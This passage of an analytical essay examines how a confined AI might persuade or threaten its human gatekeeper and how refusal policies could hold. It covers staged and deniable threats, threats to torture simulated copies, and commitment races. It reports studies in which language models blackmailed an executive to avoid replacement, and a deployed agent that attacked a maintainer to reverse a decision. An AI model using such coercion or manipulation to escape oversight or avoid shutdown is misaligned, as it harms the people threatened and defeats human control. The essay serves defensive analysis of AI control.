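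de Clippel and Zhang (2022), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, extended Kamenica and Gentzkow's method to a wide range of such errors and examined when persuasion leaves the listener worse off. That can't happen on average to a listener with correct starting beliefs who follows Bayes' rule, since they could always ignore what they heard. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) adds that releasing information gradually becomes particularly important when the listener doesn't follow the rule. A gatekeeper who updates badly may therefore be at greater risk in a long conversation than in a short one.

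The limit covers only influence through information. Kamenica (2019) separates persuasion from incentives such as payments and threats of violence, which change what a person prefers to do. An offer or a threat can lower the threshold t without changing p. For example, if a promised cure doubled the value of releasing a safe AI, t would fall from 95% to about 90%. The gatekeeper would need a separate policy, such as refusing to give in to threats, to guard against this kind of influence.

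### Ignoring arguments one cannot check

These models treat evidence as something the gatekeeper observes, such as a test result. But an argument may contain no new facts and only draw out what follows from facts the gatekeeper already knows. A perfect reasoner would have worked out these consequences without the argument, but a human gatekeeper has to judge whether the argument is sound. A superintelligence could make it far too complex for them to judge.

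In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander argues for ignoring such arguments. Alexander found the theories of the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky obviously correct, then found the rebuttals just as obviously correct, and then the replies to the rebuttals. Reading other cranks ended this back-and-forth, because their theories seemed equally well proven but contradicted one another. They couldn't all be true, so Alexander concluded that someone who knew so little about the field couldn't tell which theories were true by how well proven they seemed. Alexander now accepts what professional archaeologists say and won't change position because of a clever argument, even one with no visible flaw.

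This habit follows from Bayes' rule. If someone finds false arguments as convincing as true ones, hearing a convincing argument shouldn't change their odds that its conclusion is true. A gatekeeper should expect to be in this position with almost any complex argument a superintelligence makes about its own safety, since an unsafe AI could argue as well as a safe one. The gatekeeper can therefore admit to having no answer and still be right to refuse.

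Knowing when to apply the habit is harder. Alexander trusts ordinary reasoning in most cases and reserves the habit for notoriously deceptive arguments in unfamiliar fields. A gatekeeper who did the same would have to decide which of the AI's arguments they were able to check, and the AI could make a bad argument look easy to check. Breaking an argument into simple steps doesn't solve the problem. If the gatekeeper judges each of ten steps with 95% reliability, and their errors are independent, they get all ten right only about 60% of the time. To be 95% reliable overall, they would need to be about 99.5% reliable on each step, and the AI could hide its error in the step they are least able to judge.

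### Deciding in advance what counts as proof

A gatekeeper who ignores all arguments can still accept other kinds of evidence, but needs to decide which. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004), Glazer and Rubinstein looked for the best rule a listener can set before the speaker says anything. In their model, the speaker wants a yes regardless of the facts, and the listener has time to check only one of the speaker's claims.

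In one of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, an employer wants to hire an applicant only if the applicant did well enough on average in two previous jobs, but can interview only one of the past employers. Suppose the applicant's score in each job is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the applicant is good enough if the two scores add up to at least 1. An employer who ignores the applicant and checks the first job, hiring if the score is at least a half, makes the wrong decision a quarter of the time. If the employer instead tells applicants in advance that they must name a job in which they scored at least two thirds, checks that job, and hires if the claim is true, the error rate falls to one in six. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no other rule does better.

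The improved rule still makes both kinds of mistake. It rejects a deserving applicant who scored 0.6 in both jobs and hires an undeserving one who scored 0.7 and 0.1. Two thirds of the errors are wrongful hires, the kind a gatekeeper most needs to avoid. If a wrongful hire is 19 times as bad as a wrongful rejection, the best cut-off for this type of rule rises from 0.67 to 0.95. The employer then wrongly hires only one applicant in 441, but rejects 82% of those who deserve the job.

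Random checks work better when the truth depends on how two facts fit together. Glazer and Rubinstein imagine a lawyer who argues that a client should go free because two witnesses contradict each other. The judge has time to investigate only one of them. One testimony alone can't show whether the two conflict, so a fixed criterion for either is of little use. The judge does better by having the lawyer describe both testimonies in full, checking one at random, and freeing the client only if the lawyer described it accurately. A gatekeeper could likewise require a complete account from the AI before choosing which part to check.

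A rule like this is useful only if the listener keeps to it. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that the best rule is credible, meaning that a rational listener has no reason to abandon it once the speaker has spoken. A human gatekeeper may still be tempted to abandon it, but they have a clear standard to return to, and colleagues can see if they depart from it. Glazer and Rubinstein's later paper, *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents*, also has the listener announce and commit to conditions first. That model concerns people with limited reasoning ability, so its results may not hold for a superintelligence looking for a false story that meets the conditions.

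For release from confinement, the rule would have to name the tests, the pass marks, the number of attempts and the people who run them. That would prevent the AI from reporting only its nine passes out of 20, or presenting one finding as eight, but it wouldn't make a poor test any better. In the running example, a test is good enough only if fewer than about one in 361 unsafe AIs would pass it. An unsafe AI that recognised the test and behaved well until it was over would pass every time, no matter how early the gatekeeper had chosen the test. If no good enough test exists, the correct rule is to refuse release.

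### True messages that the gatekeeper refuses

Refusing everything also keeps safe AIs confined. When p is 0.05, this affects only one AI in 20. But a gatekeeper who is 90% sure that release is safe and needs to be 95% sure must also refuse, even though nine out of ten such AIs would be safe to release. The high threshold justifies those refusals, but people still go without the help those AIs could have given them.

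Alexander acknowledges a similar drawback. People who take strange arguments seriously are more likely to become terrorists or believe in quack medicine, but they are also the only ones who can discover that something everybody accepts is wrong. If the reasons for confining an AI were mistaken, and the AI could explain why, a gatekeeper who ignored its arguments would never find out.

The drawback of requiring strong evidence is most obvious in an emergency. Suppose a boxed AI warns that a dam will burst within the hour unless it gets control of the floodgates. The gatekeeper can't make an exception for urgent messages, because an unsafe AI would invent a deadline that leaves no time to check. But the gatekeeper can require more evidence for some responses than for others. If phoning the dam's engineers takes one unit of effort and acting on a true warning is worth 1,000 units, the call is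 worthwhile as long as the warning has more than one chance in 1,000 of being true. Handing over the floodgates needs far stronger evidence. So if the warning is true and the engineers can't act in time, the dam will burst even though the gatekeeper followed the rule correctly.

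## Threats and the policy of refusing them

A gatekeeper who distrusts every argument the AI makes can still give in to a threat, because a threat makes refusal seem worse than compliance. The standard defence is a policy of refusing threats. It is mainly meant to deter the AI from making them, and whether it succeeds depends on whether the AI expects the gatekeeper to refuse.

### The parts of a threat

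A threat that works has a demand, a harm, the means to inflict the harm, and a reason to inflict it after the gatekeeper has refused. Suppose an AI that manages a hospital's records says it will corrupt them unless it gets a network connection. Its access to the records gives it the means. A reason is harder to find, because once the gatekeeper has refused, corrupting the records won't get the AI its connection and will probably get it shut down.

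In the economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, the central difficulty with threats is that the people making them may have no wish to carry them out, either before the other party decides or afterwards. They still gain by binding themselves to do so, because if the other party believes them, they won't have to. They can stake their reputation on it, or hand the matter to an agent whose pay depends on going through with it. Seeming unreasonable also helps. In Schelling's example, a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot.

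An AI might commit itself to a threat more firmly than a person can, by writing a program that inflicts the harm automatically and giving up the ability to stop it. It could also divide the harm into stages. Schelling points out that people find the threat of a small penalty for each small refusal easier to believe than the threat of one great disaster. An AI that corrupted one day's records after each refusal would be more convincing than one that threatened to destroy them all.

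A threat also needs a promise that compliance will prevent the harm, since otherwise the gatekeeper has no reason to comply. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner, and a prisoner who would gladly promise to stay silent but can't make the promise binding. An AI that demands its release has the same problem, because once it is out, nobody can hold it to its word, and it can do more harm than before. If it demands something smaller and stays in the box, it has more reason to keep its word, but it can make another demand later.

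The target of a threat can make commitments too. A threat has to reach its target to work, so a racketeer can't extort someone who is never at home. Threats also fail against someone who is visibly unable to comply. Schelling's examples include trucks with signs saying that the driver doesn't control the lock, time locks on bank vaults, and the secret ballot, which protects voters because they can't prove how they voted. But these defences must be in place, and the threatener must know about them, before the threatener commits. If the target leaves town after the threat is sent, both sides lose, because the threatener is already committed to carrying it out.

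An institution can copy these arrangements by taking away the gatekeeper's power to comply. A gatekeeper who still reads the AI's messages and can release it has to rely on refusing.

### When a threat is worth making

Suppose the AI gains 50 units of whatever it values if the gatekeeper gives in, and loses c units if the gatekeeper refuses. If it expects a refusal with probability q, its average gain from making the threat is

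50 × (1 − q) − c × q

This is positive only when q is below 50/(50 + c). Above that, the AI does better by saying nothing.

| What a refused threat costs the AI (c) | Probability of refusal needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 0 | Even certain refusal costs it nothing |
| 1 | 98% |
| 21 | 70% |
| 50 | 50% |
| 200 | 20% |

If the AI loses only 1 unit when a threat fails, it has to be about 98% sure of a refusal before it holds back. Few people refuse that reliably, and in the AI-box games, gatekeepers who thought they would were often wrong. If the operators delete any AI that makes a threat, and this raises the loss from a failed threat to 21 units, the AI holds back when it thinks refusal is about 70% likely. A larger penalty can therefore deter threats even when people are much less reliable at refusing them.

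The deletion has to follow any threat, whether or not the AI carries it out. Otherwise the AI can bluff and back down after a refusal. It then avoids what it would lose by inflicting the harm, so its c may be close to zero.

Since q is the AI's own estimate, a refusal policy deters threats only if the AI knows about it and believes it. A superintelligence that predicts people well would be able to tell whether a gatekeeper was firm or only pretending to be. If several people can each grant the request, it will look for the one least likely to refuse. It can also spend months weakening a gatekeeper's resolve before it makes any threat.

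Deleting an AI for making threats deters it only if it otherwise expects to survive. If its operators are about to delete it anyway, the punishment adds nothing, and a threat is worth trying even if it will almost certainly fail.

### Blackmail in simulated companies

Researchers have put language models in almost this position. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in 2025, reports tests of 16 models from several developers. Each model played an email agent at a fictional company and could send messages without approval. It learned from the company's email that an executive was having an affair and was going to replace it later that day, but nobody told it to blackmail anyone. In the main version, it also had instructions to serve American interests, a goal the company was abandoning.

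| Model | Replacement and conflicting goals | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

The table shows how often eight of the models used blackmail in 100 runs of each version. None did when they faced neither replacement nor a conflict of goals. An instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced Claude Opus 4's rate from 96% to 37%.

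These rates don't show how often models would blackmail people in ordinary use. Anthropic repeatedly rewrote the scenario to make its own models misbehave, and made the honest alternatives look hopeless. The models may also have suspected a test. When Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was being tested before acting, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded it was a test. The experiment shows that models will make threats, but because the executive was fictional, it doesn't show whether people will give in to them.

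Anthropic later traced much of the problem to a gap in training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports that nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 was ordinary chat in which the model used no tools. In the blackmail scenario, the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned earlier about how AIs behave, probably including science fiction. Training on similar scenarios brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but it still misbehaved more than later models in situations unlike its training. In experiments, training on a small set of conversations in which the model advised people on ethical dilemmas worked as well as training on 28 times as much data from blackmail-like scenarios, and the improvement seemed to carry over better to other situations.

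*From 8B to Frontier*, a 2026 study of 22 models, found that blackmail had almost disappeared from some developers' models but not from others'. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never used blackmail, even when told that nobody would review their actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 95% of runs and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 99%. A commenter suggested that the lowest rates might be partly due to models recognising the test, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly did.

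Outside of tests, at least one AI agent has tried to coerce someone. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes how a maintainer of the programming library matplotlib rejected code from an autonomous agent, which then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. The agent did not threaten him first, so a rule about how to answer threats would not have protected him.

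### Refusing when giving in looks cheaper

If releasing the AI might kill everyone, giving in is worse than almost anything a boxed AI could threaten, so the gatekeeper should refuse simply because refusing does less harm. The gatekeeper needs a policy of refusing threats when the threatened harm is greater than the harm from complying, as when the AI demands only a little more computing power. The AI may also threaten the gatekeeper personally, while most of the risk of release falls on everyone else.

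Refusing threats can reduce a person's total losses, because being known to refuse prevents most of the threats. Suppose that giving in means a loss of 10 and the threatened harm is a loss of 100, so that a single refusal can lose 90 more than giving in. If someone known to give in receives 20 threats a year and someone known to refuse receives one, the first loses 200 a year and the second at most 100.

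This reasoning works when there are more threats to come. Philosophers disagree about a threat faced only once. Causal decision theory tells an agent to compare what each act would cause from now on. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) tests the theory on a case called mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and her victim $1 million each if it came out. She writes a program to publish it, and once the program is running, only a $1,000 payment from the victim can stop it. She can predict the victim's behaviour perfectly, and runs the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

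A victim who follows causal decision theory pays, because the program is already running and losing $1,000 is better than losing $1 million. The blackmailer chose that victim because she could foresee this.

Under functional decision theory, an agent considers what would happen if its way of making decisions produced each possible answer. The blackmailer bases her prediction on the victim's way of making decisions. If it leads to paying, she runs the program and the victim loses $1,000, but if it leads to refusing, she leaves the victim alone. The victim should therefore refuse even if the letter arrives, and because the blackmailer knows this, she doesn't send it.

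An imperfect blackmailer sends some letters to people who refuse to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that in 0.09% of cases she wrongly expects a refuser to pay. Refusers then lose $900 on average and payers lose $1,000, so refusing is still better. Above an error rate of 0.1%, refusing is worse, and a victim who follows functional decision theory pays. Following the theory therefore doesn't mean refusing every threat. The larger the threatened harm is relative to the demand, the lower the error rate must be for refusing to be better.

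### What the critics say

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, considers someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and will never face such a choice again. Schwarz finds it "insane" to refuse. A person who would have refused might never have received the threat, but this person has already received it and can no longer avoid it. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its case from premises the other accepts.

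If ruin is as bad as losing $1 million, functional decision theory recommends refusing to pay $1 only if the blackmailer mistakenly threatens refusers less than once in a million cases. Hardly anyone could be that sure of a blackmailer's accuracy, so in practice the theory would usually recommend paying, as Schwarz does. Schwarz still disagrees with the theory about a blackmailer who really is that accurate.

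In *A critique of functional decision theory*, MacAskill (2019) objects that the theory violates Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that someone who knows for certain what each option will lead to should choose the one with the best outcome. A victim holding the letter in mechanical blackmail knows exactly what paying and refusing will cost, yet the theory recommends refusing, which costs a thousand times more. MacAskill can accept that being the kind of person who refuses is useful while denying that the refusal itself is rational.

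Yudkowsky and Soares claim that agents who follow their theory do better. Schwarz replies that among people who have already received a threat, those who pay do better, and refusers do better only if one also counts the threats they never receive. Counting those threats is right for someone designing a gatekeeper's job, who can still influence whether threats come, but less obviously right for a gatekeeper who is already reading one.

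Both critics also consider the theory incomplete. Applying it requires working out what would happen if a fixed procedure gave a different answer from the one it actually gives, and nobody has a general method for doing this. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that this may be the largest open problem for their approach. The theory does have a place in academic philosophy, where the *Journal of Philosophy* published a version of it in Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020). But *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the debate as stuck, and suggests reading the theory as an account of which commitments to make.

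Read that way, it gives gatekeepers advice that its critics can accept. Yudkowsky and Soares note that, before any threat arrives, followers of causal decision theory would pay for a way to bind themselves to refuse. The disagreement matters only to a gatekeeper who has already received a threat and has only an earlier resolution to keep them from giving in. If the AI expects this gatekeeper to reason as Schwarz does, it has good reason to make the threat.

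Another way to get people to refuse, Schwarz suggests, is to change what they care about. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse for ordinary reasons, and blackmailers will leave them alone. An institution can get a similar effect without relying on temperament. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, a selection of passages from the book, includes the remark that a sufficiently severe and certain penalty for paying blackmail can protect the potential victim. A gatekeeper who would certainly go to prison for releasing the AI is a poor target for a threat to their reputation. But the institution would have to be able to detect every concession, including small favours.

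### If the AI commits first

A refusal policy is meant to deter an AI that considers how the gatekeeper will respond before deciding whether to make a threat. The main objection is that the AI could commit first to carrying out its threats, whatever the gatekeeper's policy. Refusing would then bring on the harm without having prevented the threat.

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that agents who care only about consequences will threaten anyone likely to give in, and will give in to any credible threat unless they are worried enough about their reputation. Each agent can therefore gain by making a commitment before it learns of the other's. Kokotajlo compares this to Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, but if both do it at once, they crash.

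Intelligence may not protect an AI from making a bad commitment, because the pressure is to commit early, before it has thought the matter through. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies but have slightly different ideas of what counts as an unreasonable demand. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war.

One reply is that committing first helps only if people give in to those who do it. If gatekeepers refuse regardless of who committed first, an AI that has bound itself to carry out its threats loses c every time and never gains the 50. An AI that foresees this won't bind itself. The reply is sound if the AI thinks about refusers before committing, but Kokotajlo doubts that it would.

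A human gatekeeper also has an advantage that another AI might lack. Kokotajlo expects AIs to make credible commitments easily because they can alter their own code. But a person can't read a superintelligence's code well enough to know whether it has bound itself, and can refuse to look at any proof it offers. The AI gains nothing from a commitment that the gatekeeper doesn't believe. It could claim that it has also committed to punishing people who refuse to look, but the gatekeeper can't check that claim either.

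Timing also favours the institution, at least at the start. Kokotajlo explains that who commits "first" in these races depends on what each side has learned about the other when it commits, not on the date. An institution can publish its refusal policy before it trains the AI, so that the AI learns about the policy before it can commit to anything. This works against an AI that takes the policy into account, but not against one that has resolved to ignore any refusal policy it learns about.

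Schelling's analysis gives some reason for hope even after a threat has failed. Carrying out the threat then gains nothing, and both sides would prefer a way out of the commitment. They may not find one, particularly if the harm is automatic.

Nobody has a general solution. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, proposed that each side avoid simulating the other until it has committed. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now argues only that the method could keep a small clash between commitments from becoming a disaster. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) still treats the question as open. It notes that credible commitments could help AIs cooperate but also lock them into incompatible demands.

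Refusing a threat can fail badly if the AI has committed itself to carrying it out and has the means to do great harm. If the AI is boxed and has few means, the harm from wrongly assuming that it is bluffing is usually limited.

### Telling threats from warnings

To follow a policy of refusing threats, a gatekeeper must be able to recognise them. Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on the baseline it is compared with. Threats are harder to distinguish from warnings than from offers, because both threats and warnings describe something bad that will happen if the gatekeeper refuses.

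Schelling distinguishes a threat to do something one would otherwise have no reason to do from a statement of one's incentives. A country that says it will fight if attacked is mostly describing what it would do anyway. For an AI, the test is whether the harm would still follow if the AI had no hope of influencing anyone. Suppose an AI says that a chemical plant will overheat if the operators switch the AI off tonight. This is a warning if the plant simply depends on the AI's calculations, but a threat if the AI rearranged the controls last month so that nobody would dare to switch it off. The gatekeeper would hear the same message in both cases and may not know what happened last month.

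The plant example also shows that a threat can be meant to stop people from acting. *National Security Strategy* (Slantchev, 2014), a set of lecture notes, calls this kind of threat deterrence, and calls a threat meant to make someone do something compellence. The threats in Anthropic's tests were mostly deterrence, since they were meant to stop the executive from replacing the models. A refusal policy would miss these threats if it covered only demands for release, and it would miss some of them if it covered only explicit threats. In one demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 wrote to the executive that it had information that could affect his personal life and that they should talk privately. Its reasoning shows that it was trying to threaten him in a way it could later deny.

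An AI can also argue that the policy doesn't apply. Schelling calls this tactic casuistry, and it can release opponents from a commitment by showing them that it doesn't cover the case at hand. A gatekeeper who has sworn to refuse "unreasonable threats" has to judge what is reasonable, and a superintelligence can argue about that. It is safer to define the policy by what the AI is asking for. Someone who will never grant network access in response to a message from the AI doesn't need to decide whether the message is a threat, an offer or a warning.

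The drawback, as with the warning about the dam, is that the gatekeeper will also refuse when the warning is true. The plant's operators can still prepare manual controls before they switch the AI off. If they delay the shutdown to do this, the AI gains time, so an AI that wants time will have a reason to issue more warnings. The operators can avoid this by checking whether the plant depends on the AI before they schedule a shutdown.

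### Enormous harms at tiny probabilities

An AI can make up for a threat's low credibility by threatening a larger harm. Suppose a gatekeeper thinks there is one chance in a billion that the AI can kill a trillion people. Multiplying the two gives an average of 1,000 deaths, which seems to outweigh almost any small favour the AI could ask for. If the gatekeeper isn't persuaded, the AI can just as easily claim a quadrillion. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger gets a wallet by describing stakes so large that even a tiny chance of them seems to justify handing it over. The threat to torture simulated copies of the gatekeeper can take the same form, since the AI chooses how many copies to claim.

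One answer to Pascal's mugging is Schelling's remark that a threat is "too large" only if its size makes people stop believing it. An AI can type a larger number whether or not it can carry out the threat, so the larger number is no evidence that it can. And the power to kill a quadrillion people is much less likely to exist than the power to kill a thousand. If the probability falls at least as fast as the harm grows, the AI gains nothing by raising the number. But people have no reliable way to assign such small probabilities, and a gatekeeper who reduced them too slowly would still lose the argument.

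Another answer to such a threat is that releasing an AI willing to kill a trillion people could make those deaths more likely, because it would have more power. If the chance that it will kill them is one in a billion after a refusal but one in a million after its release, releasing it makes the expected number of deaths a thousand times higher. This is a strong reason to refuse release, but a weaker reason to refuse something that gives the AI no new power, such as a public apology.

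The gatekeeper could also ignore every probability below some cut-off, such as one in a million, but this would be reckless as a general rule. Aircraft engineers rightly guard against faults much rarer than that, because aircraft make millions of flights. But their estimates come from tests and failure records, and nobody chose the size of the disaster to influence the engineers. A narrower rule would give no weight to an enormous harm when the only evidence for it is the word of an AI making a demand. The gatekeeper would ignore such a threat even in the very unlikely case that it was true, and philosophers still disagree about whether a perfectly rational person could accept that risk.

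## Threats against simulated copies of the gatekeeper

An AI sealed in a computer may be unable to hurt the gatekeeper, but it could still hurt someone it creates inside the computer. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, described such a threat in a 2010 scenario called "The AI in a box boxes you". A gatekeeper named Dave has refused to release the AI and is about to leave the terminal. The AI tells him that unless he lets it out, it will create several million conscious copies of him. Each copy will relive Dave's last five minutes exactly, and if it refuses to release the AI, the AI will torture it for a thousand years of experienced time. The AI then asks Dave how sure he is that he's outside the box.

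Dave might pity the copies, who would suffer because of his refusal. He also has reason to worry that he is one of them. A copy remembers Dave's life, sees Dave's terminal and believes it is the real Dave, so Dave can't tell from his memories or surroundings which he is. Turchin, in *Back to the Future*, calls this a known idea for attacking the operator of a boxed AI. Philosophers were already debating how seriously a person should take the possibility of being a copy.

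### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

*Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), by the philosopher Adam Elga, describes almost the same threat. Dr. Evil is in an impregnable base on the moon and plans to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never sends false or misleading messages, tells him that it has created his duplicate, Dup, in a replica of the base. Dup's experiences match Dr. Evil's at every moment, so both are reading the message. If Dup doesn't surrender within ten minutes, the Force will torture him.

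Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should be exactly as confident that he is his duplicate, Dup, as that he is Dr. Evil, and should surrender to avoid the risk. He can't rule out being Dup by remembering that he grew up as an evil mastermind, because Dup has the same memories and is misled by them.

This conclusion follows from an indifference principle. If several people in the same world are having indistinguishable experiences, any of them who knows this should think they are equally likely to be each of those people. The principle also applies to one person at different times. If a man knows that he will wake twice in the night and that he won't remember the first waking during the second, then each time he wakes he should think it equally likely to be the first or the second.

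Because the principle covers only duplicates "in the same world", it applies only to someone who is already confident that the duplicates exist. In a story by the philosopher Hartry Field, a maintenance man is dusting brains in vats when he notices that the label on the program feeding them experiences describes a maintenance man dusting brains in vats, so he has good reason to wonder whether he is the man or one of the brains. The principle doesn't require ordinary people to give even odds to being a brain in a vat, because a world in which they are deceived in that way is a different world from the one they believe in. Elga considers it reasonable to give such ideas very little credence (degree of belief).

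With N copies and one original, the chance of being a copy is N/(N + 1). That is 50% with one copy, 90% with nine, and 99.9999% with a million.

### The coin-toss argument

Elga derives the principle from a simpler case. Researchers duplicate a man called Al while he sleeps, and in the morning Al and the duplicate wake with indistinguishable experiences. During the night the researchers also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, and the result affects nothing. A man who wakes up then has four possibilities to consider, since he may be Al or the duplicate and the coin may have landed heads or tails. Elga makes three claims about what he should believe:

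1. The probability of heads is 10%.
2. If he learned that he was Al, the probability of heads would still be 10%, because the researchers duplicated Al however the coin landed.
3. If he learned that he was either Al after heads or the duplicate after tails, the probability of heads would still be 10%.

The second and third claims imply that being Al after tails and being the duplicate after tails are each nine times as likely as being Al after heads. The two tails possibilities are therefore equally likely, and since tails has a probability of 90%, each gets 45%. Being Al after heads gets a ninth of that, or 5%, which leaves 5% for being the duplicate after heads. He should therefore be 50% sure that he is Al, which is the sum of 45% for tails and 5% for heads.

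Elga supports the third claim, which is the controversial one, by changing the story so that the coin toss determines who wakes. Only Al wakes after heads and only the duplicate wakes after tails, while the other stays in a coma. The man who wakes knows that he is either Al after heads or the duplicate after tails. Elga argues that he learns nothing about the coin from waking, because someone was going to wake in this state of mind whichever way it landed. If he trusted his memories of being Al, he would have to conclude that the coin had landed heads. But Al could have predicted the night before that whoever woke would conclude this, even though tails was nine times as likely.

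### Objections to the principle

*A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* (Azhar, Guth and Namjoo, 2021) argues that the defence of the third claim is circular. In the coma story, who the man is depends on how the coin landed, so his opinion about one should affect his opinion about the other. If he would otherwise be 90% sure that he was Al, waking up should raise his credence in heads from 10% to 50%. It stays at 10% only if he gives equal odds to being Al and being the duplicate, which is what the argument was meant to prove. In an email exchange, Elga replied that the third claim can be assumed without a defence if people find it plausible on its own. Azhar and colleagues don't find it plausible on its own, but they still think equal odds are a reasonable default when nothing favours either possibility. They also agree that Dr. Evil should surrender, provided he fears torture more than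 he enjoys his evil plans.

Marcoci (2018), in *Monty Hall saves Dr. Evil*, argues that the defence of the indifference principle relies on the same kind of mistaken reasoning as a famous error about a game show. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it and offers the contestant the chance to switch to the remaining door. Many people see no reason to switch, although switching wins two times out of three, because they overlook the information in the host's choice of door.

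The brains-in-vats restriction may not protect ordinary beliefs as well as it seems to. Schwarz objected that if enough duplicates of a person's experiences will exist in the future, the principle makes that person very uncertain whether they have hands.

Weatherson, in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005), rejects the principle for a different reason. He thinks it wrongly treats Al's uncertainty about whether he is the duplicate like a roulette player's uncertainty about where the ball will land. The player has good reason to assign each slot a particular probability, but Al has no such reason, just as nobody has one for a war decades from now. Al could respect the symmetry between the two possibilities by giving each the same range, such as 20% to 80%, instead of exactly 50%.

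A known probability can also become vague when someone learns that it is tied to a vague one. In Weatherson's example, Jane knows nothing about horses, but she knows that Mack rolls a fair die and bets on the horse with that number. When she hears that Mack won, she learns that the die matched the winning horse, so she no longer has good reason to give each number a one-in-six chance. Weatherson thinks the same happens to the coin's probability when Al wakes up in the coma story.

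The principle can also conflict with known probabilities. Suppose Dr. Evil rolls a die and tortures Odysseus if it lands on six. Otherwise he lets him go, makes two duplicates who hear the same story, and rolls again to decide whether to torture both or make two duplicates of each. Anyone who hears the story has a one in six chance of being tortured on the next roll. But if the first six comes on the first roll, Dr. Evil tortures the only Odysseus who has existed. If it comes on the second, he tortures two of three, and on the third, four of seven. Whatever the total, the principle makes Odysseus equally likely to be any of them, so his chance of torture is more than one in two. A defender of the principle can avoid the contradiction only by giving up a natural rule for combining probabilities. Weatherson concedes that such puzzles don't refute the principle outright.

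*On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) states the general position that the laws of probability don't imply the principle, and that any defence of it must therefore rely on assumptions people find plausible. A gatekeeper can reject it without contradicting themselves. But many who doubt the proof still accept the principle, and a threat only requires that the gatekeeper accept it.

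### When complying looks better

Suppose that the AI is already running N copies. Let T be the cost of torture to a copy, and R the cost of releasing the AI, including whatever weight the gatekeeper gives to the rest of humanity. By the indifference principle, the gatekeeper is a copy with probability N/(N + 1), and refusing then costs T. They are the original with probability 1/(N + 1), and complying then costs R. Complying therefore looks better when

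N × T > R

A gatekeeper who cared only about themselves might give in to a threat against a single copy, since they might well prefer death to a thousand years of torture. For a less selfish gatekeeper, suppose that release would kill eight billion people, and that a thousand years of torture is as bad as 1,000 deaths. Release is then eight million times as bad as torturing one copy, so the AI needs more than eight million copies. If it runs ten million, the gatekeeper's own reasoning favours letting it out.

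This calculation treats the gatekeeper's choice as affecting only their own case. But exact copies in the same situation will presumably all make the same choice, so a copy who complies can infer that the original is complying too. The result then depends on whom the gatekeeper cares about.

| How the gatekeeper reasons | Cost of refusing | Cost of complying | Complying looks better when |
|---|---|---|---|
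| My choice affects only my own case | T × N/(N + 1) | R/(N + 1) | N × T > R |
| We all choose alike, and I care about my own pain and the world outside | T × N/(N + 1) | R | T is greater than R, roughly |
| We all choose alike, and I care equally about every copy | N × T | R | N × T > R |

In the middle row, adding copies barely helps the AI. A gatekeeper who reasons this way weighs one person's torture against eight billion deaths and refuses to release the AI. In the last row, pity alone gives the same result as fear did in the top row, even if the gatekeeper is certain of being outside the box.

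In Armstrong's own wording, the AI creates the copies only after a refusal. Dave still can't rule out being a copy, because a copy reliving the conversation would hear the same words. Some readers argued that he can, since the AI is still waiting for his answer and so hasn't made any copies yet, but a copy would draw the same conclusion. The timing does weaken the threat, though. If everyone chooses alike, someone who complies can infer that the AI never made any copies, so they were outside all along. They have avoided one person's torture by certainly releasing the AI, which is worse than refusing unless T is greater than R.

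### Without the indifference principle

If the principle fails, the gatekeeper may still suspect that they are a copy, but the number of copies no longer determines how strongly. On the case-by-case reasoning, a gatekeeper with credence c that they are a copy does better by complying when c × T is greater than (1 − c) × R. With Weatherson's range of 20% to 80%, complying is better across the whole range if T is more than four times R, and refusing is better if T is less than a quarter of R. Between those thresholds, the better choice depends on where in the range the gatekeeper's credence falls. When R is eight million times T, the gatekeeper should refuse.

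Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, goes further, arguing that rationality never requires any particular credence about which of several indistinguishable people one is. Once someone knows that Dr. Evil and Dup both exist, no further physical fact settles which of them is "me", and no process could have made one answer likelier. The usual argument for equal odds is that the copies win the most in total if they all bet at those odds. But someone who bets that way has already decided to count every copy's winnings equally. Adlam concludes that in practice such credences express how much a person cares about each copy.

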